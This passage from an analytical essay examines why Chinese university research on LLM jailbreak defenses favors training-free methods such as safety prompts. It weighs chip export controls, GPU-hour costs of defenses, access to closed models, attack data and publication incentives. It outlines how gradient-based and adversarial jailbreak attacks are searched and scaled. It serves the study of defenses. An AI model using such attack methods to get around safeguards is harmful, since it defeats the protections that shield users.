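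University purchases are tiny by comparison. C4ADS (2026), a US research nonprofit, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, enough to fill seven ordinary eight-GPU servers, for about $1.7 million. The true number is almost certainly higher, because C4ADS counted only chips that the records named explicitly. The count also leaves out chips that universities already owned or rented. Some orders are very small. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026) lists a tender by Shanghai Maritime University for two A800s (a variant of the A100) and ten RTX 4090 gaming cards to control a container terminal.

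Universities can also rent chips. In January 2026 the cybersecurity school at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an signed two seven-month contracts for servers with eight H200s each, to fine-tune models and train them with reinforcement learning. One contract cost 441,700 yuan, or about $63,000, according to AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026), another Reuters story. If the contract covered a single server around the clock, it provided roughly 41,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour) at about 11 yuan, or $1.50, each.

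This university has been on a US trade blacklist since 2001, so American chips should be harder for it to get than for most Chinese universities. Its ties to the military may also bring it more money than most have. Its contracts show that even a blacklisted university can still rent chips despite export controls, but one school's contracts can't show what an ordinary lab can afford.

Published papers don't show a Chinese hardware deficit either. In *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026) examined 13,921 papers from three leading natural language processing conferences. They multiplied the number of GPUs a paper reported by each chip's theoretical speed, then ranked the papers within each year. Of the ranked papers involving China, 30.4% were in the top fifth for computing power, the highest share of any country.

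That figure overstates what universities have. It includes papers from companies, and papers with industry participation reported about 85% more computing power than comparable papers without it. It also leaves out the many papers that didn't describe their hardware, and groups with too few GPUs to get a paper accepted. Still, the figure would be odd if Chinese researchers had much less hardware than everyone else.

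State computing programs could eventually give universities more compute. According to another report summarized by ETO, the government plans to invest 2 trillion yuan in national AI computing, with 80% of the equipment from domestic suppliers. There is no figure for how much of this universities would get. Domestic chips are also weaker. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of Shanghai's World Artificial Intelligence Conference, relays practitioners' view that Huawei's chips are about two generations behind the leading international ones. Developers must also spend engineering time adapting their models to domestic chips.

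The argument may be stronger if it is based on Chinese-made chips, which The Decoder reports can run AI models but are not yet suitable for training large ones. A lab with access only to these chips might find it easier to run a model with a modified prompt than to retrain it, and this pressure would be specific to China. But Hao and colleagues found that the ten most common GPU types in foundation-model papers were all Nvidia's, so domestic chips probably had little influence on research published up to 2024. They could matter more for later papers, although one Chinese company, Zhipu, has already trained a version of its GLM-5.2 model on Huawei chips.

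A more direct test would compare defenses from blacklisted Chinese universities with those from other Chinese universities. If export controls push researchers away from training, a larger share of the blacklisted universities' defenses should be training-free. Nobody seems to have run this comparison.

### What a defense costs in GPU-hours

The argument also assumes that training a defense takes more computing power than a university has. This assumption is easy to check for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the size most of the university papers use.

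The usual way to fine-tune cheaply is low-rank fine-tuning, which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. A language model stores its weights in large tables of numbers. If a table W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. Low-rank fine-tuning replaces W with

W + B · A

where B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns. The developer trains only A and B, which hold about 131,000 numbers between them, or 0.8% as many as W. This still counts as training because the correction changes the weights the model uses.

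By a rough estimate, a low-rank fine-tune of an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples takes just over an hour on one A100. Reading a token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, and low-rank fine-tuning takes about four, because the training signal also has to pass back through the model. For a model of this size, that is 32 billion operations per token. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second, and at 40% of that speed it processes about 14 million training tokens an hour. If each example is 500 tokens long and is used three times, the fine-tune processes 15 million tokens.

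CircuitBreaker, the American method that makes harmful answers break down before they appear, takes even less. It trains a low-rank correction with a loss of the form

L = c₁ · max(0, cos(h, h₀)) + c₂ · ‖g − g₀‖

Here h₀ is the original model's activations on a harmful text and h is the retrained model's activations on the same text. Their cosine is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so the first term pushes the model's internal state away from the one that used to produce the harmful answer. The second term keeps the retrained model's activations on harmless text, g, close to the original g₀. Training starts with more weight on the first term and gradually shifts toward the second. It reportedly takes about 20 minutes on one A100.

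Adversarial training takes longer because the developer has to find new attacks as the model changes. The compute it needs depends heavily on the kind of attack. A discrete attack consists of real tokens, so the search has to try many substitutions and score each one. A continuous attack adjusts the numbers that represent tokens inside the model. People can't type such an attack into a chat window, but training against it can also protect a model from attacks they can type. With ten adjustments per example, continuous adversarial training takes about 11 times as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning on the same data.

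R2D2, a discrete method published in 2024 with a test set called HarmBench, reportedly took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours. The rough rule gives a similar figure of 146 GPU-hours, assuming 100 tokens per evaluation. R2D2 runs for 2,000 steps, and each step updates eight attacks, each through five rounds of 512 candidates, for a total of about 41 million evaluations.

The table compares these methods with two training-free ones. Rent is calculated at 11 yuan per GPU-hour, the price implied by the Xi'an contract. That contract was for H200s, which are faster than A100s, so the actual rent should be lower.

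| Defense | Updates model weights? | GPU-hours to prepare | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten safety prompt | No | 0 | 0 |
| CircuitBreaker | Yes | 0.3 | 4 yuan |
| Low-rank fine-tune on 10,000 examples | Yes | 1 | 12 yuan |
| Prompt Adversarial Tuning | No | At least 5 | 50 yuan |
| Adversarial training, continuous attacks | Yes | 12 | 130 yuan |
| Adversarial training, discrete attacks (R2D2) | Yes | 128 | 1,400 yuan |

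The times for CircuitBreaker and R2D2, and the settings behind the estimates, come from general knowledge of the methods, not from new timed runs. The table is therefore accurate only to an order of magnitude, but the differences are large enough to hold despite that imprecision. Prompt Adversarial Tuning, which fits only a prefix, takes several times as much compute to prepare as a low-rank fine-tune. Even the most expensive method in the table would cost about $200 per run.

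Memory could be a tighter limit than time. Full fine-tuning needs about 16 bytes per parameter to store the weights, the gradients and the optimizer's running averages, so an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 128 gigabytes. Low-rank fine-tuning of the same model needs about 16 gigabytes for the frozen weights, plus some working space. In the papers Chen and colleagues studied, the median GPU in 2025 had nearly 48 gigabytes. A typical group could therefore do low-rank fine-tuning on one card but would need several for full fine-tuning.

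Western university groups, like several Chinese ones, have trained other defenses at modest scale. Safety-Tuned LLaMAs, led from Stanford, found that adding a few hundred safety examples to an ordinary fine-tuning dataset made a model considerably safer. Deep Alignment, from Princeton, trains a model on answers that start harmful and then turn into refusals, so that the model can still refuse after an attacker gets it to produce the first few words of a harmful answer.

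### What a shortage of chips does explain

A research paper takes many training runs, because researchers have to try different settings and models. Suppose a project needs 50 runs on four GPUs. The runs would take about 13 hours with low-rank fine-tuning and about 67 days with R2D2. The projects surveyed by Hao and colleagues had a median length of 123 days, so the R2D2 runs would fill more than half of a typical project. A shortage of chips could easily put a group off discrete adversarial training, and it may be one reason researchers developed the continuous kind.

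Full fine-tuning of a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 1,120 gigabytes of GPU memory, or 14 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. Among the 2025 papers for which Chen and colleagues had a GPU count, only 11.7% used nine or more. Running the same model takes only about 140 gigabytes, so a group with four 80-gigabyte GPUs could test a training-free defense on a model it couldn't fully fine-tune.

But most of the training-free papers described earlier test only models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. RAIN is an exception, with some tests on models of up to 70 billion. If researchers chose training-free methods mainly to save compute, one would expect more of them to use the saved compute to test bigger models.

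Testing a defense can also take more computing than training it. A gradient-based attack that scores 512 candidates in each of 500 rounds makes 256,000 evaluations for a single harmful request. By the same rough rule, that takes about 0.9 GPU-hours, so 100 requests take about 90 GPU-hours. A group that can run this test on a training-free defense has enough computing power for a one-hour fine-tune.

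Developers work at a different scale. Anthropic's papers on its guard classifiers don't seem to give the GPU-hours used to train them, so training compute can't be compared directly, but the compute needed to run a classifier is easier to estimate. Screening a trillion tokens with the 4-billion-parameter classifier that Cunningham and colleagues use for comparison would take about 18,000 A100-hours, enough for roughly 17,000 of the low-rank fine-tunes in the table. No ordinary university lab could keep up once repeated retraining, red-teaming and much larger models are included.

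A lack of chips explains quite well why universities don't build defenses on the scale of Anthropic's, but it is a poor explanation for avoiding a fine-tune that costs very little. Other obstacles could still deter a group, such as the time it takes to collect good training data or to find out why a retrained model has become worse at math. That work requires labor and expertise, which export controls don't restrict.

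Some Chinese developers say that the controls harm safety work. Several people told Graylin and colleagues that labs short of computing power have less of it available for safety testing. That is plausible for a company dividing a fixed supply of chips among training, customers and tests. But the people making this argument also want the controls lifted, and they were talking about companies building frontier models, not university groups working on small ones.

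### Costs that move to inference

Xu, Hu and colleagues point out that defenses without fine-tuning often "shift the burden to inference", so that more computation is needed when the model answers users. Of the 20 defenses they compare, seven need most of their computation during training, ten need only one round of inference, and three need several rounds. The last three, SmoothLLM, erase-and-check and AutoDefense, are all American.

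How much this matters depends on how many people use the model. Suppose a GPU serving many users at once produces 1,000 tokens a second, so a 300-token answer takes 0.3 seconds of GPU time. RAIN's fourfold slowdown adds 0.9 seconds per answer. After 4,000 answers, this adds up to an hour, about as long as the low-rank fine-tune takes. A 40-token safety reminder adds only about 0.005 seconds of reading per request, so it would take roughly 700,000 requests to add an hour.

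A university group that tests RAIN on a few hundred prompts stays far below 4,000 answers, so the method takes less compute than fine-tuning would. A popular chat service could reach that number in minutes, and would keep using extra compute for as long as the defense was in place.

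## The explanation from access to closed models

OpenAI doesn't release ChatGPT's weights, so a university couldn't retrain it even with more GPUs. Outsiders can change only the text that goes into the model and the text that comes out. If the models most in need of protection belong to American companies, a Chinese university that wants to protect them has to use a defense such as a safety prompt.

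This argument was strongest in 2023, when ChatGPT was much more capable than any open-weight model and had far more users, so a defense that worked only on Vicuna would have protected very few people.

Closed weights prevent outsiders from retraining the protected model, but not from training a separate model to filter its inputs and outputs. Llama Guard reads only prompts and answers, so a company that builds a product on ChatGPT could use it to screen them, and Xu, Hu and colleagues mark it as needing only black-box access. OpenAI also began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 in August 2023, on its own terms and without handing over the weights. Closed access therefore explains why outsiders don't adversarially train ChatGPT, but not why they would choose a safety prompt over a trained filter.

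### A defense written for ChatGPT

Self-Reminder fits the explanation best. In *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023) set out to protect ChatGPT. They stress that a web service that reaches ChatGPT through OpenAI's interface can use the method while treating the model "as a black box".

They combined 58 jailbreak prompts from a public website with ten harmful requests and tested the resulting 580 attacks on four models. The table gives average attack success rates.

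| Model | Access | No defense | Self-Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Closed, through Microsoft's Azure cloud | 67% | 19% |
| GPT-4 | Closed, through OpenAI | 20% | 5% |
| Vicuna-13B | Open weights | 87% | 70% |
| Llama-2-13B | Open weights | 14% | 5% |

The 67% overstates how vulnerable ChatGPT was to the prompts on that website, because Xie and colleagues kept only those that worked on ChatGPT more than 20% of the time. They didn't select prompts by their effect on the other three models, so the undefended rates are not a fair way to rank the four models.

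Xie and colleagues also had to improve the reminder's wording without the gradients that Prompt Adversarial Tuning needs, because OpenAI doesn't give them to outsiders. Instead, they built a "Reasoner" and a "Refiner" on GPT-4 to revise the reminder repeatedly, using results from a separate set of 370 attacks. The revised reminder blocked more attacks than the handwritten one.

The team avoided training partly because of access, but also to save the labor and computation that fine-tuning requires. They tested the reminder on two open-weight models that they could have retrained. The team also wasn't typical of mainland universities. Its two lead authors were at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and the University of Science and Technology of China, and others were at Tsinghua, Sony AI and Microsoft Research Asia. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, so the team probably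 had less trouble getting access than most.

### Restrictions on users in China

OpenAI has never officially offered its services in mainland China or Hong Kong, but many developers there used them anyway. In June 2024, the company told them it would block API traffic from unsupported regions starting on July 9. Microsoft said at the time that eligible customers in China could still use OpenAI's models through Azure data centers outside China. Google doesn't offer its Gemini API in mainland China.

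Anthropic also doesn't offer its models in China. In September 2025, it extended the exclusion to companies anywhere that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions. This mainly affected the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms, because organizations in China, including universities, were already excluded by their location.

In 2026 the US Commerce Department also barred foreign entities from using two AI models, according to the June 22 issue of 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a trade bulletin from a Shenzhen city agency. The July 6 issue reports that the department decided to revoke an export-control order on Anthropic's core models. If this was the same order, it lasted only a few weeks. The companies' own restrictions on China apparently remain in force.

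Some models are unavailable to most researchers in any country. For example, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, from general release and offered it to selected organizations for defensive work, as Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

Closed weights could make universities in any country favor prompt-level defenses. The restrictions on China are the only part of this explanation specific to the country, and they should make Chinese universities less likely than others to study these defenses, because researchers can't add a safety prompt to a model they can't reach. If the restrictions changed what Chinese researchers worked on, they probably pushed researchers toward open-weight models, which anyone can retrain.

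### Defenses that need the weights

RAIN, Root Defense Strategies, JBShield and TERM all use token probabilities or activations, so their developers can't have chosen these methods to protect ChatGPT. Anyone who can run TERM on a model has the model's weights and, with enough memory, could also fine-tune it.

Methods that use only probabilities can partly get around this. Some interfaces report the most likely next tokens, so an outsider could request one token at a time, choose among the candidates, and send the text back for the next step. This works only if the interface will continue a half-written answer, and it repeats a lot of computation. For a 200-token prompt and a 300-token answer, the model would process about 105,000 input tokens over 300 requests, instead of 200 in one request, unless the provider saved the earlier work. This approach also wouldn't supply the activations that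 JBShield and TERM need.

Xu, Hu and colleagues record what access each of the 20 defenses in their survey requires. The table below combines their labels with the earlier provisional count of institutions.

| Group | Black-box access is enough | Needs white-box access |
|---|---|---|
| Mainland Chinese universities | 0 | 5 |
| US universities | 4 | 3 |
| Universities elsewhere | 2 | 2 |
| Chinese companies | 1 | 0 |
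| US companies | 1 | 2 |
| All | 8 | 12 |

All five defenses from mainland Chinese universities need white-box access, including the two training-free ones, Prompt Adversarial Tuning and JBShield. Four of the seven defenses from American universities can protect a closed model. The access explanation therefore fits American universities better than Chinese ones, although a split this uneven would occur by chance about 7% of the time.

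The labels for Aligner and Prompt Adversarial Tuning are debatable, because both could protect a closed model once someone had prepared them. If both counted as black-box defenses, the mainland share would be two of five, still below the American share.

The survey's list also omits some text-only defenses from mainland universities. In 2023, when closed models were far ahead of open ones, a Peking University group proposed in-context defense and a Tsinghua group proposed goal prioritization. Access to closed models may well have influenced that early work, but it is a much poorer explanation for JBShield in 2025 or TERM in 2026.

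### The models Chinese groups test on

University researchers in China have had open-weight models to work with since 2023. At first these were mostly Meta's Llama models and others built on them, such as Vicuna.

| Work | Closed models | Western open-weight models | Chinese open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Reminder (2023) | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | Vicuna, Llama 2 | None |
| RAIN (2023) | None | LLaMA, Llama 2, Vicuna | None |
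| Root Defense Strategies (2024) | None | Vicuna, Llama 2, Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
| JBShield (2025) | None | Mistral, Vicuna, Llama 2, Llama 3 | None |
| TERM (2026) | None | Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 | Qwen2.5, Qwen3, Qwen3.5 |
| Security Cube's attack tests (2026) | GPT-3.5, o1-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen2.5-Max | Llama 3, Mistral | Qwen2.5, Qwen3, DeepSeek-V3 |

The supply of open models has since shifted to China. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief, describe a varied group of Chinese open-weight models with users around the world. By 2026, Chinese companies supplied nearly all the up-to-date ones, according to Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?*

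Public weights don't help a lab much if it can't load them. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has more than 2 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, its weights alone would fill 25 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, far more than most labs have. But the small models that jailbreak researchers mostly use fit easily on one such GPU.

Some Chinese researchers also still use closed models. Xu, Hu and colleagues, in Shanghai, ran their attacks on five. Four were American models that their makers didn't officially offer in mainland China, so the restrictions don't stop every academic team, though a Microsoft co-author may have helped this one get access. The fifth was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max, which American restrictions didn't cover.

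The defense tests used only open-weight models, even though Self-Reminder could also have been applied to all five closed models. One likely reason is that the comparison included CircuitBreaker, which requires access to a model's weights.

### China's October 2026 export controls

Chinese universities can study and retrain the newest models only while companies keep publishing weights. On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls that could affect this. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that a company would need a license to export a model's weights if the model met any one of these conditions:

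- Its training took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. As of October 20, no released Chinese model seemed to have reached that level, and the largest had used about a fifth as many.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters. Four Chinese models do, including Kimi K3.
- It ranks in the global top ten on measures such as overall performance, usage, training efficiency or safety.

The draft doesn't ban open weights. It exempts technology that is already public, and the government plans to grant automatic licenses for open-source exports, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, asks whether the system will amount to extra paperwork or give Beijing a new way to control open-source AI. Concordia AI took the optimistic view, calling the controls "not the end of open weight" in the headline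 of its October 29 briefing.

Since October 16, companies have had to register before licensing a covered model's weights to anyone abroad, but the easier terms for open-source releases won't take effect until the rules are final, as the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal explains in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). It isn't clear whether a company must also register before it posts weights for anyone to download. ChinaTalk points out that the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases. On November 20, Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) still described the controls as a proposal and the scope of registration as unsettled.

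Companies may hold back weights anyway. Ding and Anderson report that, after the proposal, Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. But Transpacifica notes that Alibaba was already keeping its top model closed by April 2026, apparently for business reasons, so the proposal may not be the cause.

The controls should have little effect on jailbreak research at Chinese universities. They cover exports, so a Chinese company could still share weights with a university in China. A typical test model also has less than 1% of the parameters the size threshold sets. The effect of the ranking condition is harder to predict, since it could apply to a small model that ranked among the ten safest.

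Foreign universities could lose more access under the draft. It lets them keep using a covered model through its developer's interface, according to Akin, but they would have only black-box access if the developer withheld the weights. Chinese researchers also had only black-box access to ChatGPT in 2023.

### User traffic and logged attacks

Data from a deployed product can matter as much as access to the weights when training a safeguard. A company that runs a chat service sees what ordinary users ask, which attacks people are currently trying, and where its filters make mistakes. It can label this data and train the next version of its safeguard on it. Universities don't have such data unless a company shares it.

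Researchers have found a reasonable substitute for ordinary traffic. A team from Cornell, the Allen Institute for AI and elsewhere built WildChat by offering free access to ChatGPT and publishing the conversations of users who agreed. A group led from Berkeley collected another million conversations, called LMSYS-Chat-1M, from its site for comparing chatbots. The AI developers didn't supply either collection, and researchers in China can use both.

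A million conversations are enough to measure over-refusal precisely. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless conversations. In a sample of 10,000 it would flag about five, and a count that low is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.02% to 0.12%. In a million it would flag about 500, which would put the true rate within about 9% of the estimate. A few students could read all 500 flagged conversations to check that they were harmless. The main weakness is that the conversations are old, and people may use newer chatbots differently.

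Records of attacks are much scarcer. Anthropic published about 39,000 red-teaming conversations in 2022, but they involved models far weaker than today's. Xie and colleagues found 76 jailbreak prompts on their public website and kept 58. By comparison, testers made almost 900,000 attempts against two of Anthropic's recent classifier designs, and Anthropic doesn't seem to have published those attempts. Public attacks also soon become less useful, since developers can train new models to resist them.

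OpenAI and Anthropic have given some outside researchers free credits to use their models. A university can use the credits to run its own attacks, but not to see attacks by other users. Researchers in mainland China probably don't qualify, because neither company offers its services there.

Chinese companies don't seem to have published comparable traffic or attack logs either. Even a paper with a company partner may not use the company's data. Root Defense Strategies had a co-author at Kuaishou, which has hundreds of millions of users, but the team fitted its classifier on 200 queries. Companies may share more privately, though privacy law limits what they can do with users' conversations.

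A shortage of real attacks could well push researchers toward methods that need few examples, such as JBShield, or none, such as a manually written reminder. But Western universities face the same shortage, and some training, such as the fine-tuning in SafeDecoding, also needs very little data.

A university can also generate training data with an open-weight model, as Anthropic did with its own models, though that data won't include attacks that people invent after a product's release.

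## The explanation from publication speed and reviewers

Even a research group with enough GPUs and full access to a model has to choose what to work on, and its members need publications to graduate, find jobs and win promotion. This pressure could favor training-free defenses. Studies of them may take less time, so a researcher can finish more of them, and reviewers, who recommend which papers a conference should accept, may also like them better.

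Faster studies lead to more publications only if enough of them are accepted. If a study takes t months and has a probability p of acceptance, a researcher who keeps doing such studies publishes p / t papers a month on average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a prompt-defense study takes three months and has a 20% chance of acceptance, while a fine-tuning study takes five months and has a 35% chance. The prompt-defense studies yield one accepted paper every 15 months on average, and the fine-tuning studies one about every 14. Fine-tuning yields slightly more papers because its studies are 1.75 times as likely to be accepted and take only 1.67 times as long.

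### The steps of each study

| Step | Prompt-defense study | Fine-tuning study |
|---|---|---|
| Build the defense | Write the instruction, or search for one | Collect harmful requests with refusals, and harmless requests with good answers |
| Apply it to a model | Add the text to the prompt | Train the model, then check that it hasn't become worse at other tasks |
| Try a variant | Edit the text | Change the data or settings and retrain |
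| Add another model | Reuse the text | Retrain on the new model |
| Test it | Run attacks and harmless questions | Run attacks and harmless questions |

The fine-tuning study has more steps, but training can be a small part of the work. Suppose a study covers four small models and six variants of the defense, or 24 combinations. At about one GPU-hour for each low-rank fine-tune, the training takes six hours on four GPUs. A strict test, in which the researchers rebuild a gradient-based attack against each defended model, takes about 90 GPU-hours per model for 100 requests. That comes to 2,160 GPU-hours, or about 22 days on the same GPUs, and testing a prompt defense this way takes just as long.

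Researchers can avoid most of this by reusing attack prompts that worked on the undefended model. Each test then takes minutes, and someone with a prompt defense could have a full table of results within a day. Prompt defenses therefore have the greatest speed advantage in the studies that test them least strictly.

The larger saving is probably in researchers' time. A fine-tune that goes wrong can take weeks to fix, while a researcher who writes a reminder by hand can change a sentence and test it again the same afternoon. There don't seem to be any measurements of how long either kind of study takes, so this is a guess, though a fairly safe one.

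The claim about speed is much less safe for decoding-time defenses. JBShield required separate fitting for each of five models, and RAIN required designing a search algorithm. Neither job looks quicker than running a standard fine-tuning script. The claim therefore fits Self-Reminder and in-context defense well but the later Chinese methods poorly.

### What Chinese universities count

Since the 1980s, Chinese institutions have used counts of papers in the Web of Science, an international citation database, to evaluate researchers, according to *Does the Web of Science Accurately Represent Chinese Scientific Performance?* (2018). Most top-tier universities made international publication a condition of tenure and promotion, and institutions paid cash rewards for it.

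Those counts mainly cover journals, but computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences. The usual standard in China for judging both is a list from the China Computer Federation (CCF), a professional association. The list sorts conferences and journals into classes A, B and C. An unofficial copy of its AI section, *CCF评级AI方向整理*, puts NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and ACL in class A. These are five of the largest international conferences on AI, machine learning and language processing. EMNLP, another language-processing conference, is in class B.

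Computing departments use these classes in their doctoral requirements. The table gives the requirements of four universities. They come from Harbin Institute of Technology's rules for its computing faculty (2020), Harbin Engineering University's *博士研究生申请学位学术成果要求（2021 版）* (2021), Zhejiang University of Technology's degree rules for computing (2025), and two versions of the rules for computing and related fields at the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC), *信息与智能学部研究生学位授予标准* (2023) and *信息与智能学部研究生学位申请要求* (2026). Each university defines its classes slightly differently, but all four put papers at CCF class A conferences in the top class.

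| University | Rules from | Results that are enough for a doctorate |
|---|---|---|
| Harbin Institute of Technology | 2020 | One journal paper, plus 1 A, or 2 B, or 1 B and 2 C |
| Harbin Engineering University | 2021 | One international journal paper and one Chinese core-journal paper, plus 1 A, or 2 B, or 1 B and 2 C |
| USTC | 2023 | 1 A, or 2 B, or 1 B and 2 C |
| USTC | 2026 | 1 A and 1 B, or 3 B, or 2 B and 2 C, or 1 B and 3 C |
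| Zhejiang University of Technology | 2025 | Two papers, one of them in the top class (other combinations also qualify) |

Some universities also reward speed directly. Under USTC's 2023 rules, a doctoral student who already had a master's degree could submit a thesis in the sixth semester with two class A results, in the seventh with one, and in the eighth with one class B and two class C results. Harbin Engineering University lets students defend early if they have two papers at class A conferences or four at class B ones. Zhejiang University of Technology offers early degrees to students with high grades and at least twice the required results.

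Universities start counting students' publications before the doctorate. In the 2025 edition of its doctoral application form, Beijing Jiaotong University asks applicants to list their publications with the class of each one and to leave out anything still under review. USTC also expects master's students to have at least one paper, though it accepts a patent, a research prize or a top result in a recognized competition instead.

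None of these requirements depends on the method a student uses. A NeurIPS paper on a handwritten prompt counts as much as one on a retrained model, so a student who wants to graduate on time has a good reason to choose whichever method can be published sooner. But weak papers count for less. At USTC, a paper in "Findings", a secondary track for papers that narrowly miss the main conference, drops one class under the 2026 rules, and a workshop paper at a class A conference counts only as class C, so a student with three workshop papers would still not qualify.

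Students can sometimes graduate by other routes. Changchun University of Science and Technology's computing school (2025) puts a patent in its top class if it has earned the university at least 1.5 million yuan. USTC will consider a large software system if at least five internationally known experts write in support. Harbin Institute of Technology makes an exception for students who spend years on one difficult problem without producing the required papers, if their supervisor and the degree committee approve. In principle, a student could therefore spend a whole doctorate building a trained safeguard, but it is unclear how many would risk relying on an exception.

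### The reforms since 2018

The Chinese government has been trying to weaken this system for years. *The new research assessment reforms in China* lists official documents from 2018 to 2020 opposing the "Five Only", the habit of judging people only by their papers, honorary titles, job rank, degrees and awards.

The ministries of education and science made the main change for publications in February 2020. They told evaluators to stop using paper counts and journal impact factors, and told panels to read a few "representative works" instead. In *The New Research Assessment Reform in China and Its Implementation*, Zhang and Sivertsen summarize the change as a "Farewell to 'SCI worship'", referring to the Science Citation Index, part of the Web of Science. According to *The End of Publish or Perish?* (Li, 2020), the policy covers degrees, hiring, promotion and funding.

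*New Chinese Policy Could Reshape Global STM Publishing* (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2020) explains that the policy also keeps papers as a main indicator for basic research, but not for applied research and technological development. Jailbreak defense could reasonably count as applied work. If universities had followed the policy closely, people working on defenses would have been among those under the least pressure to publish, and the career explanation would have been much weaker even before the first jailbreak defense appeared.

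They mostly don't seem to have followed the policy closely. In 2022, Times Higher Education's *China's promised research reform 'little more than PR exercise'* reported on a study of how it had spread. Sixteen provincial science departments had issued documents that echoed the ministries but offered no alternative to SCI counts. *Beyond the Binary* (2025) still presents the move away from "SCI Supremacy" as a goal.

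The degree rules also suggest that counting publications has not ended. Zhejiang University of Technology cites China's new Degree Law, makes the thesis the main basis for a degree and calls publications an "important reference". It still sets quotas by class, though it seems to let students avoid them if outside examiners give their thesis outstanding marks. USTC used to accept one class A result, but since May 2026 it has also required a class B result. These rules come from a handful of universities, which are not a representative sample.

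One likely reason is that the reform targeted SCI, which is the wrong index for computing. A university can give up "SCI worship" and still rank its students by the CCF list. The universities above haven't fully given up SCI either, since journals in its upper tiers still earn an A or a B.

A dispute in 2026 showed how much these lists matter. In March, NeurIPS said it could not accept submissions from organizations on a US sanctions list, and Chinese science associations called for a boycott, according to The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026). Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reports that the CCF asked researchers not to submit papers or review for the conference. The China Association for Science and Technology stopped counting that year's NeurIPS papers as representative works for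 its own projects (Yicai Global, 2026). NeurIPS apologized and said it had linked to a sanctions tool much broader than the law required. The association evidently expected researchers to care whether a paper counts, even though a reform six years earlier was meant to make them care less.

### Submissions and deadlines

Submissions to the conferences that count have grown quickly. NeurIPS received 9,467 in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), and it accepted 5,290 of the 2025 submissions, or about 25% (NeurIPS, 2025). AAAI's submissions grew faster, from 15,532 for its 2025 conference to 30,948 for 2026, according to its opening presentation (AAAI, 2026).

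AAAI notes in its proceedings that about 20,000 of the submissions to its 2026 conference came from China. That is roughly two thirds of all submissions, far above China's share of published AI research. The figure covers submissions, not accepted papers, and AAAI doesn't explain how it assigned papers with authors in several countries. The conference also took place in Singapore, which may have attracted more authors from Asia. Still, a class A conference with a summer deadline suits a student with a quota, and the number is consistent with strong pressure to submit.

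It doesn't show which methods those authors used. The same pressure would also lead to more fine-tuning papers, and to more papers on image recognition or traffic forecasting.

Major AI conferences have submission deadlines a few months apart. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *CCF推荐的国际学术会议 (软件工程 + 人工智能)*, a page of conference dates, lists January 28, 2026 for ICML, May 6 for NeurIPS, July 28 for AAAI and September for ICLR. ACL and its sister conferences share a reviewing system with several rounds a year. The NeurIPS and AAAI deadlines are 83 days apart, less than the 123-day median that Hao and colleagues found for projects on foundation models. Researchers could start and finish a prompt-defense study in that time, but they might not be able to finish a careful fine-tuning study.

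A missed deadline matters less when another one follows soon. A fine-tuning study that isn't ready for AAAI in July can go to ICLR in September. This makes speed less valuable, unless a group fears someone else will publish the same idea first.

Reviewing takes longer than the gaps between deadlines. For its 2027 conference, AAAI set September 24 for the first rejections, almost two months after the deadline, and November 30 for final decisions. Conferences generally don't allow authors to submit the same paper to two of them at once, so a paper gets about three tries a year. If each try had an independent 25% chance, the paper would have a 58% chance of being accepted within the year. A student who needs one class A paper in three or four years has decent odds with one good project, but a quick method helps students who need several papers, because they have to keep starting new projects.

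### What reviewers reward

The best evidence of what reviewers prefer would be their reviews. ICLR posts the reviews of both accepted and rejected papers on OpenReview, a public website, so anyone could collect a year's jailbreak defenses, sort them into trained and training-free, and compare their scores and acceptance rates. The comparison would need to include rejected papers, because accepted papers alone wouldn't show whether reviewers turn down most handwritten prompts as too simple. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, so the claim that reviewers prefer training-free defenses remains largely a guess.

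Accepted papers show that reviewers don't object to training. In 2024, ICLR accepted both RAIN and Safe RLHF, a Peking University method that retrains the protected model. NeurIPS accepted both Prompt Adversarial Tuning and Aligner that year, and chose Aligner for one of its few oral presentations. In 2025, Deep Alignment, the Princeton method that teaches a model to recover after a harmful opening, won an ICLR outstanding paper award.

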